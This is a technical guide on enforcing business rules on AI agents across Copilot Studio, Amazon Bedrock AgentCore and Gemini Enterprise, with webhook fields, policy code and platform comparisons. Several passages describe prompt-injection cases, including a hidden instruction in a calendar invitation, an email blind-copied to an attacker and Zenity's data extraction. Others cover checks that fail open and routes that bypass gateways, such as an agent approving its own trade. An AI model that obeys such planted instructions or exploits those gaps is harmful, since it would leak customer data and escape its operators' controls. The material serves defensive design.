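Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that checking everything together can also catch violations that separate controls miss, because each control has only part of the information. Suppose an agent emails a supplier about a customer. The identity system confirms that the agent may use email, the network filter allows the connection, and a content filter finds no customer numbers. None of them has a record that the agent has just read the customer database. Tallam's prototype made decisions in a few microseconds, but Tallam hasn't tested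 the full system with live agents, so the case for it rests mainly on the argument.

Even a central gateway may not have that record, because searches of knowledge sources inside the platform may never pass through it. A platform's own check can have access to more of the conversation, and it works without rerouting traffic. Some vendors make rerouting impractical, for example by supplying connectors whose address customers can't change. And if a gateway fails closed, an outage can stop agents on every platform at once.

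The retailer has to set up platform checks separately for each product, and the products don't all offer the same ones. Gourab Basu told Help Net Security that some agent frameworks may not provide a reliable point to intercept a call before it runs. If a product lacks one, the retailer has to put the check in a gateway or the receiving system.

The retailer can avoid part of this choice by separating the decision from the place where it takes effect. Basu recommends one policy engine, with a small adapter for each framework that submits proposed calls to it. Similarly, in Tallam's design one component decides, and the company's existing network, identity and data controls carry out the decision. A webhook in Copilot Studio and a gateway in front of Agentforce could then check calls against the same refund rule and write to the same log. The engine still has only the facts each adapter sends,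 so the records rule may work well on one platform and badly on another.

### What the receiving system adds

A limit in the payment system applies to every agent that calls it, including one that is missing from the registry or that an employee built yesterday on an unfamiliar product. The limit also keeps working if the retailer changes platforms. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a gateway to supplement the receiving system's own authorisation rather than replace it.

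Basu, whose company sells software for governing agents, says that checks in the destination system aren't enough on their own. His view has some support from Surapani and colleagues, who compare six placements and find that a check near the resource is harder to bypass than one near the model but has less information about the task. The destination system can often identify only the calling account. It also acts late, so by the time a payment system refuses a refund, the agent may already have told the customer that the money is on its way.

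### Where to enforce the refund rule

The retailer should enforce the refund rule in the payment system and add a check before the tool call. The payment system receives or can store the facts needed to apply the rule, and none of them depends on the conversation.

The strongest reason to choose the payment system is that it can track the total refunded on each order. If a Copilot Studio agent and an Agentforce agent each refund $90 on the same order, and each platform counts only its own refunds, both payments look acceptable. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem when a user wants one item and an agent delegates the purchase to two other agents, each allowed to buy one. Their solution checks the remaining allowance and reserves part of it in a single indivisible step. The payment system can do this for refunds by adding each one to the order's total before paying it, so that the second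 $90 needs approval.

The same total helps when an agent retries. If the payment system pays an $80 refund but its confirmation never arrives, the agent may try again. The payment system can recognise the repeat if both requests carry the same identifier. But Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may replan after a timeout and change the inputs or the tool, so the second request might have a different identifier. The total would still reach $160, and the second refund would go to a person for review.

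For this to work, each agent that issues refunds needs its own account with the $100 limit, and the payment system needs an approval record that agents can't change. If the retailer can't configure its payment system this way, it can build a small refund service that applies the rule and is the agents' only way to reach the payment system. The service would hold the payment credentials, as the tool boundary does in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, so an agent couldn't use them elsewhere.

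The earlier check, made through a webhook or gateway, can stop the $180 refund before it reaches the payment system and give the agent a reason. Microsoft says Copilot Studio's runtime check can allow or block a call, so the retailer would need a separate approval step to hold the refund while a manager decides. A mistake in the earlier check would be inconvenient, but the payment system would still reject the refund.

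### Where to enforce the records rule

For the records rule, the main check should be in the platform, before each email, because the mail server can't determine what the agent has read. In a similar case described by Surapani and colleagues, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant proposes the email. A gateway at the mail service receives a valid credential and an outside recipient, so without more information it must either block all outside email or allow this one. A check on the email tool's inputs also can't distinguish this message from one the user requested.

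A check that receives the agent's earlier steps can detect that the request came from the invitation and block the email. But if the agent sends the email by a path that avoids this check, only the mail service can refuse it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend using several enforcement points. They support this with an illustration rather than an experiment, but the recommendation follows from the information each point receives.

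For the support agent, the retailer should use a webhook if the platform sends enough history with each call. If it doesn't, the retailer can replace free-text email with narrower tools, such as the fixed stock enquiry, or require a person's approval. Most other agents don't need to write to outsiders, so the mail server can restrict their accounts to company addresses by checking only the sender and recipient. For the few accounts that may send outside the company, the server can block messages containing customer numbers, though this catches only crude leaks.

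None of this covers the support agent's chat replies, since the platform delivers them without a tool call. A text filter can look for customer numbers there too, with the same weakness. Limiting what the agent reads is more reliable. If a customer has signed in to the shop's website, the customer database can return only her record during that conversation, whatever the agent requests. The agent then can't reveal another customer's details to her unless it has another source of customer data. When a complaint arrives by email, the sender's address is weaker proof of identity than a sign-in because senders can forge it. For these complaints, the database should return only what the agent needs to handle the order, and the agent should reply to the address already on file.

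## Checking a tool call before it runs in Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio's webhook sends each proposed tool call and some of what the agent has already read to the checking service, which Microsoft calls an external threat detection system. The retailer can therefore use the webhook to apply the records rule to its support agent.

### An email with an extra recipient

Microsoft's documentation for developers includes an example. A user asks an agent to email a customer, the agent asks which one, and the user names John Doe. The agent looks up his address, and the orchestrator picks the email tool. Copilot Studio then posts this information to the checking service:

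| Information | Field | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | `userMessage` | A request to email the customer |
| Recent chat | `chatHistory` | The request, the agent's question and the user's answer |
| Results of earlier tool calls | `previousToolOutputs` | The lookup returned `customer@foobar.com` |
| The model's reason for choosing the tool | `thought` | The user wants to notify the customer |
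| The tool's definition | `toolDefinition` | An email tool with inputs for a recipient and a blind copy |
| The proposed inputs | `inputValues` | To `customer@foobar.com`, with a blind copy to `hacker@evil.com` |
| Identifiers | `conversationMetadata` | Codes for the agent, its environment, the user, the trigger and the conversation |

The blind-copy field in the proposed inputs contains a second address. That alone doesn't prove the address is wrong, because a company may have good reason to copy its accountant on an email. But the user asked for one recipient and the lookup returned one address, so nothing in the chat or the earlier results explains the second. The model's stated reason looks innocent, but it might look just as innocent if hidden instructions had added the address, so the service shouldn't rely on it.

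The service replies with `blockAction` set to true. It can add a numeric code and a reason, which in the example is a noncompliant address in the blind-copy field. Microsoft leaves it to the developer to decide what counts as noncompliant. The retailer could use this rule:

```
When the agent proposes an email:
    For each address in the to, cc and bcc fields:
        If it belongs to the company, accept it.
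        If the customer lookup returned it in this conversation, accept it.
        Otherwise, block the call.
    If every address is accepted, allow the call.
```

The rule specifies the customer lookup because other earlier results can contain an attacker's address. If the agent had read a message with hidden instructions to copy everything to the attacker, the earlier results would include that message's text. A service that accepted any address in those results would approve the email to the attacker.

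This rule checks only where the email is going, so the agent could still tell John Doe about another customer. To prevent that, the service has to identify whose records the agent has read. Microsoft describes the earlier results as "recent" and marks the field as optional, so a record the agent read early in a long conversation may be missing. Copilot Studio contacts the service before each tool call, so the service can instead store the customer's number under the conversation's identifier whenever it allows a customer lookup.

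The developer should capture a few real requests before writing any rules, because Microsoft spells the field for earlier results `previousToolOutputs` in the example but `previousToolsOutputs` in the list of fields. A service that reads the wrong field will find no history and may treat the agent as if it had read nothing.

Captured requests would also show whether the check covers searches of the agent's knowledge sources, which matters for the records rule. Microsoft's security researchers say that Copilot Studio contacts the service before it runs any tool, topic or knowledge search, but the developer documentation mentions only tools.

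### What the check can't do

The service has to respond in less than 1,000 milliseconds. Evaluating a fixed rule takes a tiny part of that, but the limit also covers network time and any lookups. For the refund rule, the service has to look up how much the shop has already refunded on the order in the payment system. The limit applies to each call separately, so the support agent's five-step refund could trigger five checks and add up to five seconds, if the policy search counts as a tool call.

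The service can't edit a call. In Microsoft's example, it can't remove the blind copy and let the rest of the email go to John Doe. It also can't return "ask", so it has to block any refund that needs approval.

Copilot Studio makes these checks only for agents with generative orchestration, and it may not check every step those agents take. Microsoft advises makers to put payments in a fixed flow. The orchestrator decides when to start the flow, but the flow runs its own steps. Microsoft doesn't make clear whether the service receives each step or only the request to start the flow. A maker who follows the advice should therefore put the $100 approval step inside the flow and not rely on the webhook to check the payment.

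### What happens after a time-out or a block

Microsoft has given two accounts of what happens when the service doesn't answer in time. Its September 2025 announcement of the feature said that the agent assumes approval and continues, and the developer documentation still said so in June 2026. But Microsoft's setup guide describes a setting for late answers and errors, which lets the agent continue by default and can be changed to block the request. Yet a note later in the guide says that the tool runs if no decision arrives within a second.

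The administrator's setting most likely determines what happens when a checker doesn't answer in time. Pangea's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collectors*, the guide to connecting a checker from the security company CrowdStrike, is the most recent account, from July 2026, and says that Copilot Studio applies whichever behaviour the administrator has configured. If so, the statements about automatic approval describe the default and may be left over from the launch. Because Microsoft hasn't corrected them, an administrator who chooses to block should test the setting with a service that waits two seconds before answering.

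The sources also differ on what happens when a tool call is blocked. Microsoft's developer documentation and CrowdStrike's guide say the agent skips the tool, while the setup guide says the agent immediately stops processing and tells the user that their message was blocked. Both can be true if "skip" describes only what happens to the tool. Every source that describes what the agent does next says it stops, and none says it continues with another step. A block therefore probably ends the agent's turn, though a test should confirm this as well.

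If the agent can't plan again after a block, a mistaken block does more harm here than in the airline experiments by Reddy and colleagues, where the agent could. Copilot Studio accepts a reason from the service, but Microsoft doesn't say whether Copilot Studio passes it to the model. A customer whose harmless request is blocked may have to start over. A block also doesn't undo earlier steps, so if the service blocks the confirmation email for a refund, the refund may already have gone out.

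### Connecting the service

A Power Platform administrator connects the service, and makers don't have to change their agents. The administrator first registers an application in Entra, Microsoft's identity system. Copilot Studio uses this registration to prove to the service that its requests are genuine, without a stored password that someone could steal. A company that builds its own service has to program it to check this proof, or strangers could send it fake requests.

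In the Power Platform admin centre, the administrator then chooses an environment, agrees to share data with the provider, and enters the application's identifier and the service's web address. The error setting is on the same form. If the Entra application isn't set up correctly, the form won't save.

An administrator can apply the connection to one environment, several environments or an environment group, and can use different checkers for different environments. The retailer could connect its own service to the group for high-risk agents and leave the handbook agent's group unchecked. An agent also goes unchecked if nobody has connected its environment, so the administrator should compare the list of connected environments with the agent registry.

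The check also runs while a maker tests an agent. In CrowdStrike's guide, the administrator confirms the connection by sending a message in the agent's test pane and looking for the resulting event. Each request includes whether the agent is a published version, so a service could, for example, block every refund from an unpublished agent.

It is less clear whether Microsoft considers the feature finished. A notice to administrators, reproduced by itelio, gave 10 December 2025 as the date for general availability, but that date seems to have slipped. The setup guide still carried a preview label in February 2026, and in late June, Microsoft's release plan still listed general availability as due that month. The plan gives a full date for released features, and this one had none. On 28 June, *Copilot Studio* (Sanfilippo, 2026), a roadmap from the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft, also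 described Defender's monitoring of these agents as in preview.

The feature was therefore still a preview at the end of June 2026, and there is no clear public confirmation that Microsoft has released it since. On 2 July, Microsoft (2026) moved Copilot Studio news to the Microsoft 365 Roadmap, where readers can now check for a release. Microsoft says that preview features aren't meant for production use and may have restricted functionality, which is another reason to keep the main refund check in the payment system.

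### Defender, another vendor or the company's own service

Microsoft Defender takes the least work to set up. According to Microsoft's researchers, it evaluates the intent and destination of each action, using the context that Copilot Studio sends. Microsoft says in its overview of Defender's protection for agents that the product looks for prompt injection, unsafe use of tools, exposed credentials, data leaving the company and unusual patterns of activity.

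When Defender blocks a call, the user gets a notice and the security team gets an alert. The alert is only informational, so a team that filters out minor alerts could miss it. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, if the company hasn't connected Microsoft 365 to Defender, blocking still works but the alerts don't appear in the Defender portal.

Defender's accuracy is hard to judge because Microsoft's descriptions give no figures for how many attacks it catches or how many harmless calls it blocks, and they don't cite an independent test. A company that wants these figures will probably have to test Defender on its own agents.

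Even a very accurate attack detector wouldn't enforce the refund rule. A customer who asks for $180 back on a broken lamp isn't attacking anyone, and Microsoft's account of the Copilot Studio check doesn't mention a way to enter a limit on refunds. Defender is more useful for the records rule, but only against leaks that look like attacks. It may not flag an employee who asks in good faith for a customer summary to send to an agency.

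Microsoft is also extending Defender beyond this webhook. For agents registered in Agent 365, Defender can inspect users' prompts and tool results as well as proposed calls. Petri's *Microsoft Defender Adds Runtime Protection for AI Agents in Agent 365* reports that it also inspects the responses of Copilot Studio agents. This might help with leaks in the support agent's chat replies, but neither Microsoft nor Petri makes clear whether Defender can stop a reply before the customer receives it. Trent's guide to the newer settings explains that the default rule records matching activity but lets it go ahead, and that an administrator has to add a custom rule to block it.

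Several other security companies sell checkers for the same webhook, but not all of them use everything it sends. CrowdStrike's AIDR examines only the tool's name and inputs. In Microsoft's example, it would check the blind-copy address but ignore the conversation showing that nobody asked for it. It could still catch the problem with a list of permitted addresses, but not with a rule about what the agent read earlier.

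In other settings, AIDR's rules can alter text, for example by removing sensitive data. Copilot Studio can't accept an altered call, so AIDR reports the problem and allows the original to run. If the retailer set a rule to strip customer numbers from outgoing email, the agent would send the email with the numbers still in it. To enforce the records rule, the retailer has to set AIDR to block the email instead.

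If the retailer runs its own service, it can use every field and write its own rules. For the refund rule, the service could pass the Rego policy the tool's name and inputs, along with the order's unapproved total from the payment system, and return a block if the policy's result is "ask" or "deny". But the retailer has to keep the service running and fast enough, and work out for itself how to recognise attacks.

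The settings form takes one web address, so the retailer apparently can't connect both Defender and its own service to the same environment through this webhook. If the retailer has developers to maintain its own service, that service is the better choice for the support agent, because the records rule depends on history and on knowing which tools return customer records. Defender is a sensible default for agents that read untrusted text but aren't subject to a precise company rule. A retailer without developers could use Defender for the support agent too, but would then have to enforce the records rule by restricting the agent's tools.

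### What the outside checker receives

Each check sends part of the conversation to whoever runs the service. This can include the customer's message, the recent chat and whatever earlier tools returned. In the lamp refund, the check on each of the four later steps may send the order details again.

Microsoft doesn't let customers choose which of this data to share. The retailer can't leave out home addresses, for example, even if the checker never uses them. A check meant to keep customer records inside the company may therefore send those records to another company. The records rule concerns email, so this doesn't break it, but the retailer presumably wrote it to control who gets customer data.

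Microsoft warns that an outside provider may handle data differently from Microsoft and may store or process it in another region. It makes the customer responsible for checking that the provider's terms meet applicable regulations. For example, a retailer that has promised to keep shoppers' data in Europe has to confirm where the checker runs and stores its logs.

AIDR does not analyse the chat when it checks a tool call, but it logs the latest message, the conversation history and the tool's inputs unless an administrator limits logging to metadata. Logging only metadata leaves less customer data with the vendor, but it also leaves investigators with less evidence after an incident.

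If the retailer runs its own service in its own region, no outside security company receives the data. The service's logs could still become a second store of customer records, with weaker access controls than the original database. The retailer can avoid this by logging only the decision, the rule and the conversation ID, and looking up the conversation in Copilot Studio when someone needs the details.

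An administrator can disconnect the service from an environment at any time, which stops both the sharing and the checks. A company that can't accept a provider's terms has to rely on controls that don't send conversations outside the platform.

### Controls inside the platform

The data policies that separate connectors and require users to sign in work without a webhook, but makers don't always get a clear explanation of what they block. Microsoft describes a status page, in preview, where a forbidden tool appears greyed out with an icon that explains why. A maker who has already built an agent may get less help. According to Microsoft's troubleshooting guide, someone who tries to publish an agent that breaks a policy sees a message saying that validation failed and to try again later, which won't help if the policy stays the same. The maker can download the details and send them to an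 administrator, so the retailer should tell makers to do this instead of waiting.

Copilot Studio also has content moderation, which filters hateful, sexual and violent content and content about self-harm. In February 2026, Microsoft added a setting that controls how strict this filter is for individual prompts, according to its *What's new in Copilot Studio*. None of the filter's categories covers a $180 refund or a list of customers, so a stricter setting would not help enforce either of the retailer's rules. It could also filter out a customer's description of an injury from a broken lamp.

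Copilot Studio's built-in filters against prompt injection look for hostile instructions in what users type and in outside material, such as documents and email. In February 2025, Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* (2025) announced stronger protection against instructions from outside material, switched on by default. According to itelio's *Microsoft Copilot Studio*, makers can also review the messages that the default protection has blocked to see whether someone is attacking their agent or the filter is rejecting ordinary customers.

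These filters need no setup and share no data with an outside checker, but they can miss attacks. In July 2025, Zenity used a malicious email to extract customer data from its replica of a Copilot Studio agent, even though the stronger protection was already in place.

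## Applying one rule on several platforms

Copilot Studio's webhook can't check agents that employees build on other platforms. Suppose the retailer's furniture team has an agent that calls its refund tool through Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, and the customer service team has one in Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace platform for agents. Finance wants the same $100 limit on all of them. AgentCore is mainly for programmers, but low-code agents can also use its gateway if their platforms can connect to an outside MCP server.

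### Five questions for each platform

For each platform, the retailer needs to know whether an outside service can check a tool call before it runs and what that service receives. It also needs to know whether the service can block, alter or hold the call, what happens if the service doesn't respond, and which calls bypass the check.

In AgentCore, a company can add an interceptor, a small function that the gateway runs before it contacts the tool. AWS's *Types of interceptors* lists the function's inputs and outputs. Gemini Enterprise can send its agents' calls through a server called Agent Gateway. According to Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions*, this gateway can use an authorization extension to get a decision from an outside service. Google Cloud's guide to importing agents lists the calls that bypass the gateway.

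| Question | AgentCore | Gemini Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Can an outside service check a call first? | Yes, through an interceptor | Yes, through an authorization extension |
| What does it receive? | The tool's name and inputs, plus the request headers if an administrator turns them on | The headers alone, or the headers and the full request, depending on the type of policy |
| Can it block, alter or hold the call? | Block and alter; one vendor's interceptor also holds calls for a short time | Block and alter; holding is not documented |
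| What if it doesn't answer? | The interceptor guide gives no rule | An administrator chooses whether the call continues |
| Which calls escape the check? | Any that don't go through the gateway | Calls between Gemini Enterprise agents, and calls to the platform's own data connectors |
| Date of the source | Interceptor guide undated | Extension guide undated; list of exceptions as of August 2026 |

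All of Google's sample extensions let the call continue if the check takes longer than one second. A company that copies them without changing this setting gets a check that fails open.

The retailer should ask Salesforce, ServiceNow and n8n the same questions and test the answers. MuleSoft Agent Fabric can check the Agentforce calls that reach its gateway. ServiceNow can make an agent ask for confirmation before it uses a tool. The retailer should find out who gives that confirmation, because a clerk who confirms their own $180 refund hasn't obtained a manager's approval. If a platform such as n8n has no suitable outside check, the retailer can put the limit in the refund tool itself.

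### How AgentCore checks a refund at its gateway

When the furniture agent proposes a $180 refund, it sends the call to the gateway. AWS shows how the gateway turns a refund call into a request that its policy engine can evaluate:

| Part of the request | Value for this refund |
|---|---|
| Principal | The signed-in user, or the AWS identity of the caller |
| Action | The refund tool |
| Resource | The gateway |
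| Context | The tool's inputs, including the amount |

The engine denies calls by default, and a "forbid" rule overrides any "permit" rule. The rules are in Dogwood, the extension of Cedar that can refer to earlier events. The retailer could write the refund rule like this, replacing `refund-gateway` with the gateway's full identifier:

```
permit (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund",
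    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when {
    context.input.currency == "USD" &&
    context.input.amount_cents > 0 &&
    context.input.amount_cents <= 10000
};

permit (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when temporal {
    formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"Shop___get_approval"::response{
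        eventResource: resource,
        input.order_id: context.input.order_id,
        input.amount_cents: context.input.amount_cents,
        input.currency: context.input.currency,
        output.approved: true
    }
};
```

The first rule permits refunds of up to $100. The second permits a refund of any size if, within the past hour, the approval tool returned "true" for the same order, amount and currency. This second rule is modeled on an example in AWS's *Temporal policies*, in which an agent needs approval before it sells shares.

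AgentCore denies the call for the $180 refund rather than holding it while a manager decides. The agent then calls the approval tool, a small service that the retailer has to build. The service sends the request to a manager and returns the answer to the agent, which then proposes the refund again.

The rule has to test the approval tool's output, because the agent writes the input. A walkthrough by AWS engineers, reproduced in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), gets this wrong. Its rule for large share trades looks for an approval call whose input has the status "approved". Unless another control restricts that tool, the agent could approve its own trade by setting the status to "approved".

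The history these rules use covers only one session. The calling software chooses a session ID and sends it in a header with each request. AWS says that if the engine contains even one rule about past events, requests without this header fail. Adding the second refund rule could therefore block every agent whose platform can't send the header. AgentCore also keeps separate histories for different users, even if they send the same session ID. If a manager recorded an approval under their own login, it would go into a different history, so the agent itself has to call the approval tool.

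A new session starts with an empty history, so these rules can't keep a reliable total of the refunds on an order. A customer who gets $90 today could get another $90 in a new conversation tomorrow. Simultaneous calls cause a similar problem within a session. InfoQ (2026) describes an AWS example in which three $2,000 transfers arrive before any has finished, so a rule that adds up completed transfers counts none of them. The payment system should therefore keep the total. It should also mark each approval as used before it pays, because the second rule above would allow the same approved refund twice within an hour.

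An interceptor can fill some of these gaps because the company writes the function and can make it look up the order's total in the payment system. To block a call, the function returns its own response, which the gateway passes to the agent without contacting the tool. When the Japanese IT company Classmethod tested this with a user who lacked permission, the gateway refused the call early, as expected.

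### How Gemini Enterprise uses permissions

Gemini Enterprise relies first on permissions. An administrator lists the company's agents and tools in Google's Agent Registry. Each agent has its own identity, and the administrator then gives that identity permission to use particular tools. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway checks for that permission and blocks the call if there is none. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, a permission can depend on the tool's name and on whether the tool can change data or only read it.

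Like other identity permissions, these don't depend on the amount, so they can't enforce the refund rule as it stands. The retailer could write an authorization extension that reads the amount, but it has to choose a policy type that passes on the body of the request, which contains the amount. Google's example of a custom extension uses a type that passes on only the headers, so a service built from that example would never receive the amount.

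The retailer can avoid the extension by replacing the refund tool with two tools:

- `refund_without_approval` refuses any refund that would take the unapproved total on the order above $100.
- `refund_with_approval` sends the request to a manager and pays only after the manager agrees.

The retailer's own refund service enforces both limits, so the gateway only has to recognise the tools' names. This also works on other platforms that can only allow or block a whole tool. If the agent picks the wrong tool, either a small refund waits for a manager or the refund service refuses a large one.

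The switch to the gateway needs careful planning. Google Cloud's *Route Gemini Enterprise traffic through Agent Gateway* warns that connecting an app immediately reroutes all its existing agent traffic. The gateway blocks calls that lack explicit permission, so working agents could stop as soon as the administrator saves the setting. Google offers a dry-run mode that checks permissions without enforcing them. The app's owner also has to import each tool from the registry under its exact registered name.

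The exceptions in the table matter more for the records rule. If the agent reads customer records through one of Gemini Enterprise's own data connectors, the gateway gets no record of it. Google includes custom MCP servers among these connectors. But Google Workspace's *Set up Agent Gateway for Workspace MCP ingress* describes a setting that connects MCP servers in Gemini Enterprise to a gateway, so the exception may be narrower than the table shows. An administrator can test this by forbidding a harmless tool on such a server and asking an agent to use it.

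### One refund rule in three versions

The retailer should keep one central text that doesn't depend on any platform:

```
Refund rule, version 1
1. An agent may refund up to $100 in total on an order without approval.
2. Above that, a manager must approve the order number and exact amount.
3. Refuse a refund in another currency, or one without a positive amount.
```

Each platform supplies different facts for applying it.

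| What the rule needs | Copilot Studio webhook | AgentCore rule | Gemini Enterprise extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount | In `inputValues` | In `context.input` | In the request body, if the extension receives it |
| The person asking | A code for the user | The user's details, or only the caller's AWS identity | The agent has its own identity; the user's may not be available |
| Earlier refunds on the order | The service asks the payment system | Only those in the same session | The extension asks the payment system |
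| A pause for approval | No; the service has to block | No; the agent gets approval and tries again | Not documented |

Some differences are only in names and are easy to handle. Input types need more care. AWS treats an amount differently depending on whether the tool defines it as an integer or as a number, which becomes a decimal. The `10000` in the refund rule works only if the tool defines the amount as an integer in cents.

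The basic refund rule treats everyone alike, so it works without the user's identity. If finance let senior staff refund up to $300, the rule would need to take the user's role into account. In AgentCore, a rule can check a person's role if they signed in through OAuth, a common sign-in standard. If the platform connects with an AWS identity, the rule gets only that identity. If a low-code platform used one shared login for all its agents, the rule couldn't be applied differently to the trainee and the head of customer service.

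None of the three versions can hold a large refund while a manager decides, so the retailer needs the approval service on every platform. It should build this service once and let all the agents use it.

Translating a rule also introduces mistakes, even when specialists do it. In *AWS just made the case for deterministic policy at the MCP gateway*, the security company PolicyLayer wrote a refund rule in two notations. The Cedar version reads the amount from `context.amount`, but AgentCore keeps a tool's inputs under `context.input`, so the engine should reject the rule. This mistake is fairly harmless because the administrator gets an error.

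The AWS engineers' walkthrough contains more serious errors. One rule is meant to stop an agent from trading after 15 minutes without contact from an adviser, but as written it permits trades only in that case. Another is meant to cap total trades at $60,000, but it adds up a cost from price lookups instead of from trades.

The walkthrough's rules also don't enforce its requirements together. It requires a recent price for every trade and an approval for large ones, but it writes each requirement as a separate permit rule. Since one permit is enough, a small trade that needs no approval would go through even with an old price. A department that added a generous permit for the refund tool would loosen the retailer's limit in the same way. If several teams can write rules for one engine, the central limit should be a forbid rule, because no permit can override it.

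These mistakes are easy to miss because the rules look plausible. The retailer can catch many of them by testing every version with the sample refunds it used for the Rego rule.

### Adapters and a common record

The retailer can avoid most of this translation with the arrangement that Gourab Basu recommends, a single policy engine with an adapter for each platform. The adapter converts the platform's request into a common record, such as this one for the lamp refund:

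```json
{
  "platform": "copilot_studio",
  "agent": "support-agent",
  "user": null,
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "args": {
    "order_id": "48213",
    "amount_cents": 18000,
    "currency": "USD"
  },
  "state": { "unapproved_cents": 0 }
}
```

The `tool`, `args` and `state` fields match what the retailer's Rego rule reads, so the engine can use that rule for every platform. Affinidi's *OPA policy input reference* documents a similar record in a commercial product. That record contains the user's verified details, the tool's name and inputs, and the agent's identity.

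An adapter does its work in five steps:

1. It checks that the request really came from the platform.
2. It replaces the platform's names for the tool and its inputs with the common ones, and converts dollars to cents if necessary.
3. It gets the order's unapproved total from the payment system.
4. It sends the record to the policy engine.
5. It puts the answer into the form that the platform expects.

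In the fifth step, both "ask" and "deny" become a block in Copilot Studio. AgentCore's interceptor can instead return a message that the agent needs to call the approval tool. On either platform, the adapter should log the original answer, or an auditor can't tell a forbidden refund from one that was waiting for a manager.

An adapter must not fill in facts that are missing from a request. If a request has no currency and the adapter adds "USD", the rule accepts a refund that it should have denied. Similarly, if the adapter doesn't recognise a tool, it should pass on the original name, so that default deny blocks the call and someone notices the new tool.

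Gateways that share a protocol are easier to connect. In *Governing AI agents at the gateway with Cerbos and agentgateway*, Olivier (2026) uses one set of Cerbos rules to decide which models an agent can call, which tools it can use and what each tool call may request. The gateway, which is open source and unrelated to Google's, calls Cerbos through the ext_authz protocol. Google's custom extensions can also use ext_authz, but those that read the body of a request must use a different protocol, ext_proc. The retailer could therefore reuse an ext_authz service to check which agent is calling, but it would need a new adapter to check the amount in the body.

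Even with a common record, the records rule needs an identifier that passes from one platform to the next, so that the separate histories can be linked. AgentCore can carry a session through several of its own components in one AWS account and region. If the request passes through other software, that software has to forward a special token. If agents can pass work between platforms without such an identifier, the retailer should restrict the email tool itself.

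### Changing the limit everywhere

When finance lowers the limit to $75, a central engine needs one change. Each adapter gets a decision based on the new limit the next time it queries the engine, unless it stores old decisions to save time. The engine should include the rule's version number in every decision so that an administrator can search the logs for calls that still used the old limit.

Limits inside a platform take more work. A developer can generate each platform's version from the central text, but someone has to install it and confirm that it's running. The retailer should lower the payment system's limit first, so that it blocks refunds above $75 immediately, even if some other copies still allow $100. The tool called `refund_without_approval` can keep its name, but one called `refund_up_to_100` would now mislead the model.

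In AgentCore, adding or updating a rule about past events ends every open session. The next request in each session fails with an error, and the agent has to start again with an empty history. A refund that a manager has already approved may then need a second approval. The retailer can reduce the disruption by changing these rules when few sessions are open and by also recording approvals in the payment system.

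### Products that promise one policy everywhere

Several security companies sell ready-made adapters. Akto's documentation describes an interceptor for AgentCore that sends each call to Akto's service. If the service rejects the call, the gateway returns an error and the tool never runs. Akto says the interceptor blocks calls by default if the check fails. It says the interceptor can also wait for a person's approval, but only until the function's time limit expires, so a busy approver may not answer in time. These claims are specific enough for a customer to test, but they come from the company that sells the product.

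For Gemini Enterprise, SecureAuth's product instead acts as an MCP server between the agents and their tools, and each employee signs in to it under their own name. SecureAuth promises to check and record every MCP tool call that Gemini Enterprise makes, but it can do this only if the customer connects all its MCP tools through SecureAuth's server.

Other claims are harder to test. Google Cloud lists security companies whose products connect to Agent Gateway, including Palo Alto Networks and Ping Identity. The description of Palo Alto's product says it can help validate every agent action against company policy, but gives no figures for how many violations the product stops or how many harmless calls it blocks. The listing is evidence only that the products can connect to the gateway.

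Microsoft's Agent 365 combines functions that buyers can easily confuse. Its registry lists agents from other platforms, including Agentforce. Defender can raise alerts about agents and block some of their tool calls, and a tooling gateway sits between agents and their tools. An Agentforce agent that issues a refund inside Salesforce can appear in the registry even if the refund doesn't go through the gateway. When the retailer records which check each tool passes through, it should count the gateway only if the tool uses it and the rule blocks calls rather than just recording them.

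IBM's open-source agent CUGA has a policy layer that administrators can change without retraining the model. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes five kinds of policy. Two can stop an action. An Intent Guard rejects a forbidden request before the agent starts work, and Tool Approval pauses the agent before it uses a sensitive tool. The other three add instructions to the model's prompt, add advice to tool descriptions, or reformat the final answer.

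In a demonstration, a user asks CUGA to delete every contact in a customer database, and an Intent Guard rejects the request. In a second scenario, an attacker has reworded the request to get past the guard. The agent writes code to delete a database, but Tool Approval finds the sensitive tool in the code and waits for a person's approval. This second check is stronger because it depends on what the agent is about to do rather than on how the user phrased the request.

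Tool Approval would enforce the refund rule only roughly, because it matches the tool and the paper doesn't describe a way to set an amount limit. An $80 refund would wait for approval too. The retailer could again use two refund tools. It should also test what happens if the agent writes code that issues ten refunds in a loop, since CUGA pauses before the code runs and one approval might cover all ten.

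Shlomov and colleagues tested CUGA on 27 insurance tasks and 26 business-process tasks. With all three models they tried, the agent completed more tasks in both sets when it had the policies. On the business-process tasks, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 28.5% to 66.2%, though it used more than three times as much text.

These results measure how often the agent finished its task correctly, not how many forbidden actions CUGA stopped. In a closer study of the business-process tasks, the researchers used five policies that give the model instructions or warnings about tools, and none requires approval for a tool call. The researchers also match each policy to the test tasks it fixed, so the gains may be smaller on new tasks.

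CUGA's policy layer is also part of CUGA's own agent software. It keeps the rules separate from the model, but it can't check an agent in Copilot Studio or Agentforce. To use it for the refund rule, the retailer would have to rebuild its refund agents in CUGA.

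## Judging actions that no fixed rule settles

Some policies depend on what words mean, so code can't check them by comparing fields. Suppose the retailer doesn't want its support agent to give legal advice, and a customer whose lamp burned her hand asks what she can do. "You can return the lamp within 30 days" restates the shop's policy, while "you would probably win if you sued the manufacturer" is legal advice. A search for "sue" would block a harmless reply to a customer called Sue and miss "the manufacturer owes you compensation".

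The same difficulty arises when a check must determine whether an action fits the user's request or whether a document contains hidden instructions. For example, the refund rule allows a $90 refund to the customer the shop overcharged by only $10, and recognizing that the refund is too large requires interpreting her message.

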